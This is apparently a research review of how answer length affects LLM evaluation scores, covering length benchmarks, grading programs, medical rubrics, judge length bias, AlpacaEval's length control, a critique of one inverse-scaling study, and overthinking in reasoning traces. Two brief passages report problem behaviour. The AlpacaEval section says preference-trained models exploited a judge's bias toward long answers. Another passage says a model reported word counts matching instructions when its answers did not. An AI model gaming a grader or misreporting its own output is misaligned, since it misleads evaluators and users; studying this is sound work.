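On LIFEBench, an answer 10% too long scores 82, while one 10% too short scores 61. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues penalized short answers more because a reader can cut extra text but can't restore missing text. That is reasonable for everyday use, but it means LIFEBench penalizes verbosity less than an exam or application form that rejects anything over the limit.

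Of the 26 models, 23 scored below 60 on hitting an exact length, but 19 scored above 90 on staying under a maximum. So most of these models could keep their answers short when the prompt set a maximum.

The length score fell most on summarisation, by 18.8 points, but this doesn't mean that the summaries were worse. The long source texts, of 10,000 to 15,000 words, may partly explain the drop. When the researchers cut source texts to different lengths and asked models to continue them, 21 of the 26 models kept to the requested length less well as the source grew.

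Larger models had no consistent advantage in staying under a maximum. Llama 3.1 improved from 82.3 with 8 billion parameters to 88.8 with 70 billion. Qwen2.5 fell from 97.6 with 7 billion to 93.8 with 72 billion, and Qwen3 from 97.2 with 32 billion to 95.6 with 235 billion. The comparison between ordinary and reasoning models is more consistent:

| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
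|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96.8 | 96.5 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 99.9 | 97.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 96.7 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 97.2 | 93.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.2 | 90.2 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 95.6 | 89.9 |

The reasoning version did worse in all six pairs, though sometimes by very little. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 99.5, so reasoning doesn't make a model exceed its limits. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

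Models miss length limits partly because they misjudge how much they have written. In *LIFEBench*'s examples, models asked to give a word count at the end of each answer went over short limits while underestimating their own length. GLM-4-9B-Chat gave counts that matched the instructions even when its answers did not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote a draft in its reasoning trace, counted the words and revised it. *LIFEBench* describes this as a partial remedy for short limits that still fails for long ones.

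### Finding the answer in a long reply

Many fixed-answer tests use a program to extract the answer from the reply before comparing it with the key. A model can lose a mark for a right answer if the program does not find it.

Under a typical grading rule, the position of extra words matters more than their number. Heo, Han and colleagues (2026) describe such a rule in the *KMed-31B Technical Report*, which they used to reward a medical model during training. The model puts its final answer between two tags. A program takes the text between them, converts it to lower case, removes everything except letters and digits, and compares the result with the key. If the key is "myocardial infarction", the program accepts "Myocardial infarction." but rejects "myocardial infarction (heart attack)", although the addition is correct. Extra words outside the tags lose no marks unless the response reaches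 the length limit, in which case it scores zero.

For diagnoses, Heo and colleagues had an LLM judge review the failed matches and accept any that differed only in wording. One model they tested rarely followed the required format on multiple-choice questions, so they instead graded it by the first option letter in its reply. That works for a reply that starts with "B" and then explains why, but a crude program using this rule might read "A common mistake here is..." as a choice of option A.

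Marks lost this way lower a model's score, but they don't show that it reasoned badly. To find out whether length made the model less accurate, researchers need to read the failed replies or regrade them with a more flexible method.

### Rubrics that subtract marks

Open-ended questions have no single right answer that a program can check for, so graders often use rubrics. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, has 48,562 criteria that 262 physicians wrote for 5,000 conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains. A model's score on one conversation is the sum of the points for every criterion it meets, including negative ones, divided by the total positive points available.

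If the positive criteria for a question add up to 20 points, a short reply that earns 12 of them scores 60%. A longer reply that earns 16 but loses 6 for recommending a dangerous dose scores 50%. Without the dangerous dose, it would have scored 80%. Harmless padding doesn't lower the score under this rule, and every added sentence is another chance to meet a positive criterion.

Other medical rubrics use different penalties. In *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, a reply gains 6 points for passing one safety criterion and loses 5 for failing it, but loses only 1 for a formatting failure. Medical experts who answered the same questions averaged 94 words, while typical model replies ran to 200 to 500. *ClinConsensus* (2026) requires a reply to meet a threshold for how much of the rubric it covers, whereas on HealthBench strength on some criteria can make up for gaps in others. A threshold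 can heavily penalize omissions, but it does not by itself discourage extra text.

OpenAI therefore adjusts its HealthBench scores for length. It ran several of its models at different verbosity settings to estimate how much extra length raises the score. An answer of 2,000 characters receives no adjustment. For each additional 500 characters, OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points on HealthBench, 3.92 on a harder subset called HealthBench Hard, and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, which uses conversations from clinicians. Shorter answers gain points at the same rate. On HealthBench Professional, the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56.6 with answers averaging 2,894 characters. The 894 characters above 2,000 lowered its score by 2.6 points, to 54.0.

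Heo and colleagues report that adjusting for answer length changes how models rank on HealthBench Hard. Before the adjustment, their 31-billion-parameter model, KMed-31B, scored 51.5 in its thinking mode, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 42.3 and the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.7-Code at 34.3. The length of its answers probably helped it outscore the far larger Kimi model, although concerns about verbosity usually focus on larger models. Heo and colleagues had also trained KMed-31B to ask for missing information, which HealthBench rewards. They leave the problem of keeping the gains with shorter answers to future work.

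Heo and colleagues also compared two versions of a model, one rewarded during training for each rubric criterion separately and the other given one overall rating on the rubric. The first version wrote answers about twice as long. It led on HealthBench Hard by 56.2 to 50.5 before adjustment for length, but afterward it scored 3.8 and the other version scored 31.9. At OpenAI's rate, a loss of 52 points implies answers of about 8,700 characters. The OpenAI models in the August report averaged less than 3,000 characters, so a straight-line penalty may be a poor guide for answers nearly three times as long, which makes the size of the adjusted gap uncertain.

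Developers also take the length adjustment into account. *MDIA* (2026) describes a system of several cooperating models that its developers tuned for HealthBench Professional. They told it to cut filler but never drug doses, warning signs or possible diagnoses, and its average answer fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. At OpenAI's rate, this reduced the penalty by 4.7 points. But in the developers' own data, answers under 2,000 characters had the lowest average score, 0.47, compared with 0.68 for those between 2,000 and 3,000 and 0.71 for those between 4,000 and 5,000. The shortest answers left out content that the rubric required.

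### How LLM judges respond to length

A judge that gives an overall rating or picks the better of two answers has more freedom than one that works through a list of criteria. Recent tests suggest that many LLM judges still prefer longer answers, though some don't.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had the same models rank all the answers. Answers that were twice as long ranked 1.31 places better on average, about the same as the 1.22-place advantage judges gave their own answers. In simulated consultations with patients, twice the length went with ranking 1.66 to 3 places better.

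These comparisons control for which model wrote each answer and its position in the list, but not for the answer's quality. A longer answer to a medical question may well be more complete, and completeness was one of the five criteria. The physicians' review was unfinished when the paper came out, so nobody yet knows whether doctors would rank the answers the same way. But completeness can't explain the results of an experiment Ansari and colleagues cite, in which LLM judges gave high scores to long medical answers even when the researchers had paired them with unrelated questions.

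Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, controlled the content more directly. He expanded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding anything of value, so that a fair judge should call each pair a tie. His bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one:

| Judge | Bias towards the longer answer |
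|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With 50 pairs, a score of −0.12 means Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one, which could be chance. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are much less likely to be chance. When Soumik instead cut answers off partway, all five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time, so a judge can recognise useful length and still reward padding.

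Formatting had a larger effect than length on every judge except Llama. All the judges except GPT-4o strongly preferred answers with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content (bias scores from 0.40 to 0.76). Long answers often have more formatting, so some of the apparent preference for length in other studies may be a preference for formatting.

People also prefer longer responses to some extent. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which tested spoken conversation, measured this bias at 17.3% for LLM judges and 12.9% for human judges. Borisov and colleagues cite an analysis that attributes most of the advantage of long answers to the additional information in them. If so, the judges are often rewarding useful information, though the question may not have called for it.

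A preference for length is also different from unreliability on long texts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) sorted the items in six datasets by length and checked how often LLM judges were right. Accuracy did not consistently fall as the texts got longer, and on one dataset some judges did better on the longer ones.

### Scoring answers as if they were equally long

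The best-known correction for length comes from AlpacaEval, an early LLM-judged test. For each of its 805 instructions, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with a baseline model's, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily a prompt could change that score. The baseline, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, scored 50% against itself by definition. It scored 22.9% when told to be as concise as possible and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

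Their correction estimates what would have happened if both answers had been the same length. They fit a statistical model to the judge's past decisions:

P(win) = logistic(model + length + instruction)

The formula adds three terms and uses the logistic function to convert the sum into a probability of winning, with a sum of 0 becoming 50%. The first term measures the tested model's quality relative to the baseline. The second depends on the difference in length between the two answers, and levels off so that an enormous difference counts for little more than a large one. The third accounts for some instructions being harder than others. Setting the length term to zero and recalculating gives the corrected score. If a model's length term were 0.8 and the other two were zero, it would win 69% of comparisons before the correction and 50% after it.

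The correction narrowed the range for GPT-4 Turbo from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between pairs of answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. Claude 3 Opus, which wrote shorter answers than the baseline, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. The models that fell furthest were open ones trained on human preferences, and Dubois and colleagues suggest that such models had been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers.

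Both this method and OpenAI's adjustment correct for all length, not just needless length. OpenAI's formula still subtracts points from a 4,000-character answer when the question needs one that long. AlpacaEval's correction removes the whole statistical effect of length, including any part that reflects useful detail.

The correction doesn't fully prevent manipulation either. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), researchers changed only the length they requested from one model, and its length-controlled score varied from 23% to 29%. They argue that many prompts leave the desired length unclear, and that evaluators should state a length limit in the instruction. The grader then has a definite rule to apply, and the model is given that rule before it starts writing.

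## Do larger models fail fixed-answer tests because they write too much?

On a fixed-answer test, extra words do the most harm when they change the answer. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (March 2026), Hakim argues that large models elaborate too much on some fairly simple problems, introduce errors, and lose to small models that they would often beat if the prompt asked for a short answer. Hakim's numbers are striking, but the experiment's design leaves other explanations open.

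### What Hakim did

Hakim gave 1,485 problems to 31 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The problems came from five standard tests: GSM8K (school maths in words), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), ARC-Easy (school science), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and MMLU-STEM (exam questions in science and mathematics). The models used greedy decoding, so they always picked the most probable next token.

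For each problem, Hakim compared the average accuracy of small models (up to 10 billion parameters) and large models (70 billion or more). Large models led by more than 5 points on 48.1% of the problems. Small models led by more than 5 points on 115 problems (7.7%), which Hakim calls inverse-scaling problems. The small models' average lead on these was 28.4 points.

Hakim then gave the 115 problems to three small models (up to 3 billion parameters) and four large ones (32 to 405 billion), using three prompts. The control prompt was the original one. The brief prompt set a limit, such as 50 words for a maths problem or a letter and one sentence for a multiple-choice question. The direct prompt asked for the answer alone. Hakim did not cut off replies that exceeded these limits.

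| Prompt | Large models | Small models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 40.2% | 84.4% | 44.2 points |
| Brief | 66.5% | 81.3% | 14.8 points |
| Direct | 61.7% | | |

(The small models' figures follow from the gaps that Hakim reports.)

The brief prompt cut the large models' answers by 60%, from 197 tokens to 78, and the small models' answers by only 15%. The score of Llama-3.1-405B, the largest model, rose from 41.5% to 67.2%. On two tests, the large models went from trailing the small ones to leading them, by 7.7 points on GSM8K and 15.9 points on MMLU-STEM. BoolQ was the only test where brevity did not narrow the gap.

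Hakim concludes that large models can already solve many of these problems but that standard prompts hide this ability. The same instruction hardly changed the small models' scores, so Hakim treats overlong answers as a fault specific to large models. Large models also did better with brief working than with none, which Hakim takes to mean that reasoning helps on these problems until there is too much of it.

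Changing the prompt and measuring the result gives better evidence than a correlation between length and errors. Four large models scored higher on 115 problems with the new prompt, but it is much less clear whether brevity caused the improvement.

### How choosing the problems can create the result

Hakim tried the brief prompt only on 115 problems that large models had done badly on, so its effect on the other 1,370 is unknown. A gain of 26.3 points on those 115 adds only about 2 points to the average over all 1,485. A drop of 2.2 points on the rest would cancel that gain. This could easily happen, since the rest include hundreds of problems on which large models were ahead and may have needed to write out their reasoning.

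Choosing the problems this way can also create a gap where there is no real difference between the models. Hakim's text gives ten small models and eleven large ones, but the table of models in the same paper lists 19 with up to 10 billion parameters and only four with 70 billion or more. Suppose the table is right, and that each of these 23 models has a 70% chance of solving any problem, independently of the others. Size then makes no difference at all. But four models are so few that their average jumps around from problem to problem:

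| Large models that are right | How often | Small models needed for a lead of over 5 points | Chance of that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 of 4 | 8.4% | 1 or 6 of 19 | nearly 100% |
| 2 of 4 | 26.5% | 11 of 19 | 92% |
| 3 of 4 | 41.2% | 16 of 19 | 13% |
| 4 of 4 | 24.0% | impossible | 0% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the products gives 38%, the share of problems on which small models would beat large ones by luck alone. Their average lead on those problems would be 26 points, close to the 28.4 that Hakim found. With the text's count of ten and eleven models, that share would be about 45%.

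Now suppose that a new prompt gives every model a fresh 70% chance on the problems it picked out. The large models' scores recover because their bad luck doesn't repeat, and the small models' scores slip a little:

| | Large models | Small models |
|---|---|---|
| Luck alone | 48% → 70% | 74% → 70% |
| Hakim's results | 40.2% → 66.5% | 84.4% → 81.3% |

If a teacher takes the questions a good student happened to miss and asks them again in different words, the student will usually do better, whatever the new words are.

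This calculation doesn't show that Hakim's result is luck. Real models tend to fail on the same problems, and the large ones are better overall, which is presumably why only 7.7% of the problems qualified rather than 38%. Also, a reworded prompt doesn't give a model a completely fresh try. If the table is right, two of the four large models in the second experiment, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model, fell below the 70-billion cut-off, so their results weren't used to choose the problems. A third, Llama-3.1-70B, isn't in the table. Luck in the choice of problems should have affected these three models less.

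However, Hakim says that the large models in the second experiment were chosen partly because they strongly tend to overthink. This is a second selection effect that favours models whose scores had room to recover, and Hakim accepts that it makes the 67% reduction in the gap an upper bound.

Greedy decoding may not rule out luck, even though the same prompt should always produce the same answer. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) ran four models with greedy decoding under seven different token caps. They found 1,193 cases in which a model finished with a right answer under a lower cap and a wrong one under a higher cap, and they interpreted these as overthinking. Ordinary variation between runs is a likelier cause, because the prompts never mentioned the cap, and a cap has no effect on a reply that ends before reaching it.

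The selection also undermines several of Hakim's significance tests. These tests found that small models beat large ones on the 115 problems and that accuracy on them falls as models grow (r = −0.39), but Hakim chose those problems because small models did better on them.

The reversals in the paper's title are based on very few problems. Of the 115 problems, 34 came from BoolQ, 57 from ARC-Easy and CommonsenseQA combined, 13 from GSM8K and 11 from MMLU-STEM. On 13 problems, a lead of 7.7 points is a difference of one problem.

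### What else the brief prompt changed

Hakim's printed control prompt for multiple-choice tests is the question followed by "Answer:". The brief prompt asks for a letter and one sentence of explanation. The grading program looks for a letter and marks the reply wrong if it finds none. A reply of "evaporation" instead of "B" is therefore marked wrong, and the brief prompt makes such replies much less likely. So the brief prompt changed the answer's format as well as its length.

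If format mattered, brevity should have helped most on the three multiple-choice tests. If length mattered, it should have helped most where the inverse-scaling problems had drawn unusually long answers. The middles of Hakim's published confidence intervals allow a rough comparison:

| Test | Large models' gain with the brief prompt | Extra length of answers to inverse-scaling problems |
|---|---|---|
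| ARC-Easy | 53 points | 2 tokens |
| MMLU-STEM | 43 points | 29 tokens |
| CommonsenseQA | 34 points | −1 token |
| GSM8K | 21 points | −9 tokens |
| BoolQ | 8 points | 18 tokens |

On the three multiple-choice tests, the gains have little to do with length, except perhaps on MMLU-STEM. On GSM8K, one of the two tests where the order flipped, answers were slightly shorter on the inverse-scaling problems than on those where large models won.

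BoolQ was the only dataset where answers to inverse-scaling problems were significantly longer, at 121 tokens against 104. If length caused the failures, BoolQ should have been a good candidate for the brief prompt, but it benefited least. The format explanation fits this result better, because BoolQ's control prompt already told models to reply with only "Yes" or "No". The brief prompt allowed ten words and asked for a reason, so its instructions called for longer answers than the control's did.

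(The width of Hakim's intervals is less useful than their middles. All five for length extend exactly 10 tokens either way, and the one for MMLU-STEM excludes zero even though the accompanying test is not significant.)

Format alone can change scores greatly. The 2026 paper *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* describes a test of Llama-3.3-70B, one of the large models in Hakim's table, with and without its chat template. The template is the set of standard markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Adding it raised accuracy from 84.5% to 91.0% on English multiple-choice questions and from 33.5% to 80.5% on a version that used symbols. The graders looked only at the first token of each reply, so the length of the reply could not have affected the scores.

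Hakim's DeepSeek results also look more like a format problem than a reasoning problem. The table lists that model as a base version, which has had no post-training. A base model may answer correctly and then continue with a new question of its own, and Hakim's program sometimes takes the answer letter from the last sentence. On the inverse-scaling problems, the model's accuracy ranged from 8% to 35% across the five tests, although guessing would get about half of the BoolQ questions right. The choice of problems would also lower these figures, so they are only weak evidence of a format problem.

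Hakim checked the grading program by hand and found that it had read 98.5% of 200 randomly chosen replies correctly. This is reassuring about the study's overall averages, but less so about the 115 inverse-scaling problems. At an error rate of 1.5%, the program would have misread about 690 replies across 31 models and 1,485 problems. The four large models in the table produced only 460 replies to the inverse-scaling problems, and selecting problems that large models "failed" will tend to pick out misread replies.

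Hakim also read 100 of the large models' failures and classed many as over-reasoning, defined as verbose incorrect logic. The share ran from 41% on CommonsenseQA to 82% on BoolQ. Misread letters therefore can't explain all the failures, since many involved real mistakes in reasoning. But the length of a wrong reply may not have caused the error. BoolQ again fits the length explanation badly, because it had the most over-reasoning but gained the least from brevity.

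Hakim stopped every reply at 512 tokens, which may also have lowered some scores. Guedes de Souza and Panisson show that a cap of this size can put a small model ahead. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 21.2% with a 512-token cap, while the 70-billion-parameter version scored 13.6%. With a 1,024-token cap, the larger model scored 40.9%, the highest of all four models.

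The cap probably matters less for Hakim's easier problems. On GSM8K, the larger Llama already scored 62.4% at 256 tokens, compared with 41.7% for the smaller one. Large models in Hakim's experiment also averaged 197 tokens under the control prompt, so most of their replies presumably finished.

Hakim ran three checks and found no sign that memorised test questions explain the pattern. The control prompts did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, so the models elaborated without being told to. Hakim grants that greedy decoding may exaggerate the effect, that five tests of knowledge and reasoning provide no evidence about other kinds of writing, and that the experiment doesn't show why large models would need a brevity instruction.

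The small models barely reacted to the same instruction, which is the best argument for a fault specific to large models. But the small models already scored 84% on these problems, so they could not have improved by 26 points. They also shortened their answers by only 15%, so the experiment shows little about how a large cut would affect them.

Brevity may still account for some of the gain. The GSM8K result is the hardest to explain by format, since a maths answer is a number under either prompt. But that result comes from only 13 problems, which is too few to support the general claim.

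### Long answers as a sign of trouble

If large models' wrong answers are longer than their right ones, the length could have caused the errors, but a model might also write more because it is already failing.

Zhang and colleagues looked at this in 2024 with 14 models of that period, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3. They chose questions with correct answers of one to three tokens, told the models to answer as concisely as possible, and called any reply of more than three tokens verbose. They graded by recall, which extra words can't lower and may raise by luck, so this rule if anything favours verbose replies. They still scored lower on average on all five sets of questions:

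| Questions | Recall, concise | Recall, verbose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qasper (research papers) | 62.8 | 42.4 | 20.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 65.8 | 53.1 | 12.7 |
| NarrativeQA (books and film scripts) | 39.0 | 29.7 | 9.4 |
| NQ30 (answer hidden among 30 documents) | 54.6 | 45.3 | 9.3 |
| LongBench (facts from several texts) | 50.5 | 41.9 | 8.7 |

Concise replies did better in 63 of the 70 model-dataset pairings. The exceptions include Gemini 1.5 Flash on NarrativeQA and Claude 3 Haiku on LongBench, where verbose replies scored about nine points higher.

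In the Llama 3 family, the 70-billion-parameter model gave verbose replies 14% of the time, the lowest rate of any model, compared with 32% for the 8-billion version. When the larger model was verbose, however, its recall fell slightly more, by 13.5 points against 11.5 for the smaller one. Someone who agrees with Hakim could say that extra words do more damage in a larger model. It is equally possible that the larger model is verbose only on questions that are very hard for it.

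Zhang and colleagues favour an explanation based on uncertainty. They measured uncertainty in three open models by how low a probability each model assigned to its own words, and in one closed model by how much its answers varied over repeated attempts. All four models were more uncertain when their replies were longer.

They also looked at the first token of some replies. When a model was confident, one informative token was much more probable than the others. When it was unsure, the probabilities were more even, and it often began with something safe, such as a word from the question. It then had to complete the sentence, which made the reply longer. On this account, the model is already unsure before it writes anything superfluous.

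That evidence is correlational, and harder questions may cause both uncertainty and longer replies. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether shorter replies from the same model would be more accurate. Their remedy was to pass the question to a stronger model whenever a weaker one gave a verbose reply, which treats length as a warning sign.

An error can make a response longer. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) compares several attempts by Qwen3-8B to find the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. One attempt reached the right answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. Another began the same way but miscalculated a remainder as 13 instead of 33, so it rejected 97, went on testing larger numbers, and settled on 353 after 3,032 tokens. The second attempt was twice as long because of this error, and stopping it at 1,500 tokens would not have corrected the arithmetic.

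Other studies find the same link between length and error, but most cannot explain it. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters answered trivia and other factual questions. A randomly chosen wrong answer was longer than a randomly chosen right one 67% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The paper suggests that a model adds detail to keep a false answer coherent, or that one mistake leads to others. Under either explanation, the first error comes before most of the extra text.

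Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same comparison on eight newer models and found a stronger link. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the wrong answer was the longer one 84% to 93% of the time. The highest figure came from Gemma-3-27B, which had no reasoning training, so the pattern isn't limited to reasoning models. On multiple-choice tests the range was only 52% to 80%. Althoubi's explanation is that open mathematics problems vary widely in difficulty, and answer length varies with difficulty.

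Althoubi also reports that the grading program counted replies as wrong when it could not match them to any option. These replies were longer than others, especially from the Gemma models, so some of the apparent link between length and error on multiple-choice tests comes from the program. This complication is also relevant to Hakim's grading.

The evidence for the comparison with human hesitation is weaker. Althoubi counted words such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's answers. The count seemed to predict errors, but after Althoubi controlled for length, it predicted them no better than chance. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so about three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge.

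Wrong answers are longer than correct ones on some tests but not on others. *MolecularIQ* (2026) reports that the ten best models on a chemistry test wrote more when they failed. But on a set of difficult Korean questions in *KAIO* (2025), most models showed no detectable difference, and two wrote more when they were right. GPT-5 averaged 8,807 tokens for correct answers and 5,532 for incorrect ones. A short answer to such a hard problem may mean that the model stopped reasoning too early.

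Length is more likely to cause errors in a conversation, because each reply becomes part of the next prompt. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that longer replies were associated with lower scores on five of six tasks. It suggests that long early replies contain more of the model's own assumptions, which then mislead it in later turns. The finding is again a correlation, and most fixed-answer tests have only one turn.

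### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have directly replicated Hakim's experiment on 2026 models, and the newest model in the original is from 2025. Some later studies test parts of the claim and give it little support.

*AdversaRiskQA* (2026) used questions that contained a false statement, such as the claim that milk protects against prostate cancer. Within each model family, larger models were generally more accurate and often wrote shorter answers. The least accurate answers tended to be under 200 characters, probably because that left no room to correct the false statement.

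In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) come closest to testing brevity on unselected problems. They gave Qwen3-14B 198 questions from GPQA and 500 from MMLU-Pro, a harder ten-option version of MMLU. One prompt that stated a token limit and asked for concise reasoning shortened the reasoning by 12–17%. When they stopped the model at the same point with and without this prompt, accuracy differed by −0.9 to +2.0 points, with no consistent direction.

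A second instruction asked the model to reason concisely and prioritize an early usable answer. When Carlon and colleagues stopped the model at 512 tokens, this instruction raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59.7% to 63.5%. Part of the gain came from finishing sooner, as the share of questions the model had completed correctly by then rose from 18% to 32%. At 2,048 tokens the gain was 1 point, which could be chance. A request for brevity can therefore help under a cap as tight as Hakim's, although the gain here was 4 points rather than 26. The comparison is loose, because Qwen3-14B is a reasoning model and the shortening happened in its reasoning trace.

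Studies that cut length in other ways have not found large gains either. *Concise-9B* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3.5-9B that generates 39% fewer tokens and scores 85.9%, against 86.5% for the original. The blog post *I Tested The Viral Caveman Prompt On 100 Coding Tasks* describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to write tersely. The model used about 14% fewer tokens and solved 83 of 92 tasks rather than 86, a difference that could easily be chance. These models were apparently writing text they didn't need, but it wasn't lowering their scores much.

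*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) compares model sizes, but only at 2 and 4 billion parameters and only in models that read images as well as text. Ordinary wordiness didn't improve accuracy at either size. Step-by-step reasoning did, but by less in the larger models. This is consistent with larger models needing fewer words, but it doesn't show that the extra words make them wrong. The models also had different training data.

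None of these studies gives small and large models the same brevity instruction on unselected problems, so Hakim's central claim is untested rather than refuted.

### The experiment that would settle it

A better experiment would use several sizes of model from one family, all with post-training and with thinking switched off. It would give each of them every problem, not only the ones that large models failed, under prompts that change one thing at a time:

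| Prompt | Difference from the one above |
|---|---|
| A. Hakim's control prompt | |
| B. The same request in other words | Wording |
| C. Gives the options and asks for the letter or number in a set place | Format |
| D. As C, in at most 50 words | Short answer |
| E. As C, in at least 200 words | Long answer, compared with C |

If luck in the choice of problems explains Hakim's result, large models should already recover on the inverse-scaling problems under prompt B, which changes the wording. If format explains it, they should recover under prompt C. If Hakim's explanation is right, large models should gain more than small models between C and D, and lose more between C and E.

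Prompt E would also help to show whether long answers cause errors or result from hard problems. In most existing evidence the model chooses the length, so hard problems get long answers. In this test the researcher sets the length, and the same problem gets both a short answer and a long one. If large models were equally accurate under C, D and E, their long wrong answers elsewhere would be a sign that the problems were hard.

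Carlon and colleagues have already used a similar design to test whether the announced limit itself caused the effect. They compared nine prompts on the same questions, including one prompt with an irrelevant number. They found no clear benefit from matching the announced limit to the point where they stopped the model.

To study the inverse-scaling problems separately, researchers could select them with prompt A and use prompt B as the baseline, so that recovery from chance failures under A would not count as improvement. They should also sample several answers to each question, since a single greedy answer may not show how close the model came to giving a different one.

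The grading would need more than two categories. Jiang and colleagues count replies as right, wrong or unfinished, and a fourth category could hold finished replies that the program can't read. Separating unfinished replies from wrong ones can change a conclusion. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026), raising the cap for one Qwen model from 20,000 to 100,000 tokens improved its overall accuracy in the main experiment by helping it finish more often, but accuracy among the valid replies stayed about the same.

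The test would also need more problems than Hakim used. If a brevity instruction changed 15% of a model's answers from right to wrong or wrong to right, the margin of error over 1,485 problems would be about 2 points either way, which is as large as the benefit Hakim's results imply for the full set. With 6,000 problems, the margin would fall to about 1 point, small enough to detect a 2-point gain and to show whether large models gain more than small ones.

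## When does further reasoning turn a right answer into a wrong one?

A reasoning model can reach the right answer partway through its trace, keep going, and finish with a wrong one. This is the clearest way over-reasoning can lower a score, because the model would have scored higher if it had stopped sooner. Researchers can't detect this from the final score, so they have to check what the model would have answered at earlier points in the trace.

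### Finding the point where the model could have stopped

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, split each trace into steps, mostly at paragraph breaks and before words such as "Wait" or "Therefore". They gave the model the first step of its own trace, added the marker that ends its thinking, and made it state a final answer. Then they did the same with the first two steps, the first three, and so on. (For traces of more than 30 steps, they tested about 30 evenly spaced points.) If a trace has N steps and the model first answers correctly after k of them, then

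redundancy = 1 − k/N

One problem gives the domain of log x², the values of x for which it is defined, as x < a or x > b, and asks for a + b. The domain is every number except zero, so a and b are both zero. DeepSeek-R1 established this in the first of its 86 steps, which makes the redundancy 1 − 1/86, or 98.8%. In the other 85, it checked whether "log" meant the natural logarithm, tried other interpretations of the problem, and derived the same result in a dozen ways. On another problem, about converting between number bases, R1 needed all 45 steps, so the redundancy was zero.

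Reasoning past a right answer loses marks only if the final answer is wrong. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, call this extra reasoning verbose overthinking if the final answer is still right and harmful overthinking if it is wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 12. A model whose successive answers are 10, 12, 12 and 12 has only wasted time, while one that gives 10, 12, 12 and 15 has lost the mark. A model that gives 12, 15 and 12 also counts as verbose, although it was briefly wrong.

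### How much of the trace comes after that point

Zhai and colleagues tested four reasoning models on 60 problems from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, with three traces per problem. They measured redundancy only in the 1,880 traces that ended with the right answer:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Redundancy, GSM8K | Redundancy, MATH-500 | MATH-500, judged by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 | 67.5% | 61.3% | 52.0% |
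| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 30 | 90.6% | 90.9% | 31.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 32 | 92.5% | 91.0% | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 77.8% | 69.0% | 58.2% |

In six of the eight combinations of model and test, the first step alone was enough to reach the answer in at least half of the correct traces. The largest model was more redundant than the smallest but less redundant than the two middle ones, so redundancy did not rise steadily with model size.

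For the last column, the researchers gave the same partial traces to GPT-4o-mini, a model without reasoning training, and told it to rely only on the reasoning provided. Qwen3's redundancy fell from 90.9% to 31.0%, which suggests that when Qwen3 answers correctly after one step, the solution is often not in that step. Qwen3 may work out the answer without writing it down, or it may remember it, since the MATH problems have been public since 2021. The high figures in the middle columns therefore show only that the model could have stopped early.

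Zhai and colleagues also deleted single steps from complete traces. On MATH-500, this changed the answer in only 80 of 8,507 cases. This is weaker evidence of waste than it seems, because a trace usually restates its result near the end, and deleting an earlier step leaves that result in place. For QwQ-32B, the last 5% of the trace was enough on its own to produce the answer every time.

Because these measurements leave out traces that ended wrong, all the excess they find is wasteful rather than harmful.

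### How often models lose a right answer

Caldarella and colleagues included traces that ended in a wrong answer. They split each trace at line breaks and tested the model's answer at every point, including the start, before any reasoning. To force an answer, they appended a statement in the model's voice that it had suddenly got the answer. The harmful rate is the share of all questions on which the model was right at some point but wrong at the end.

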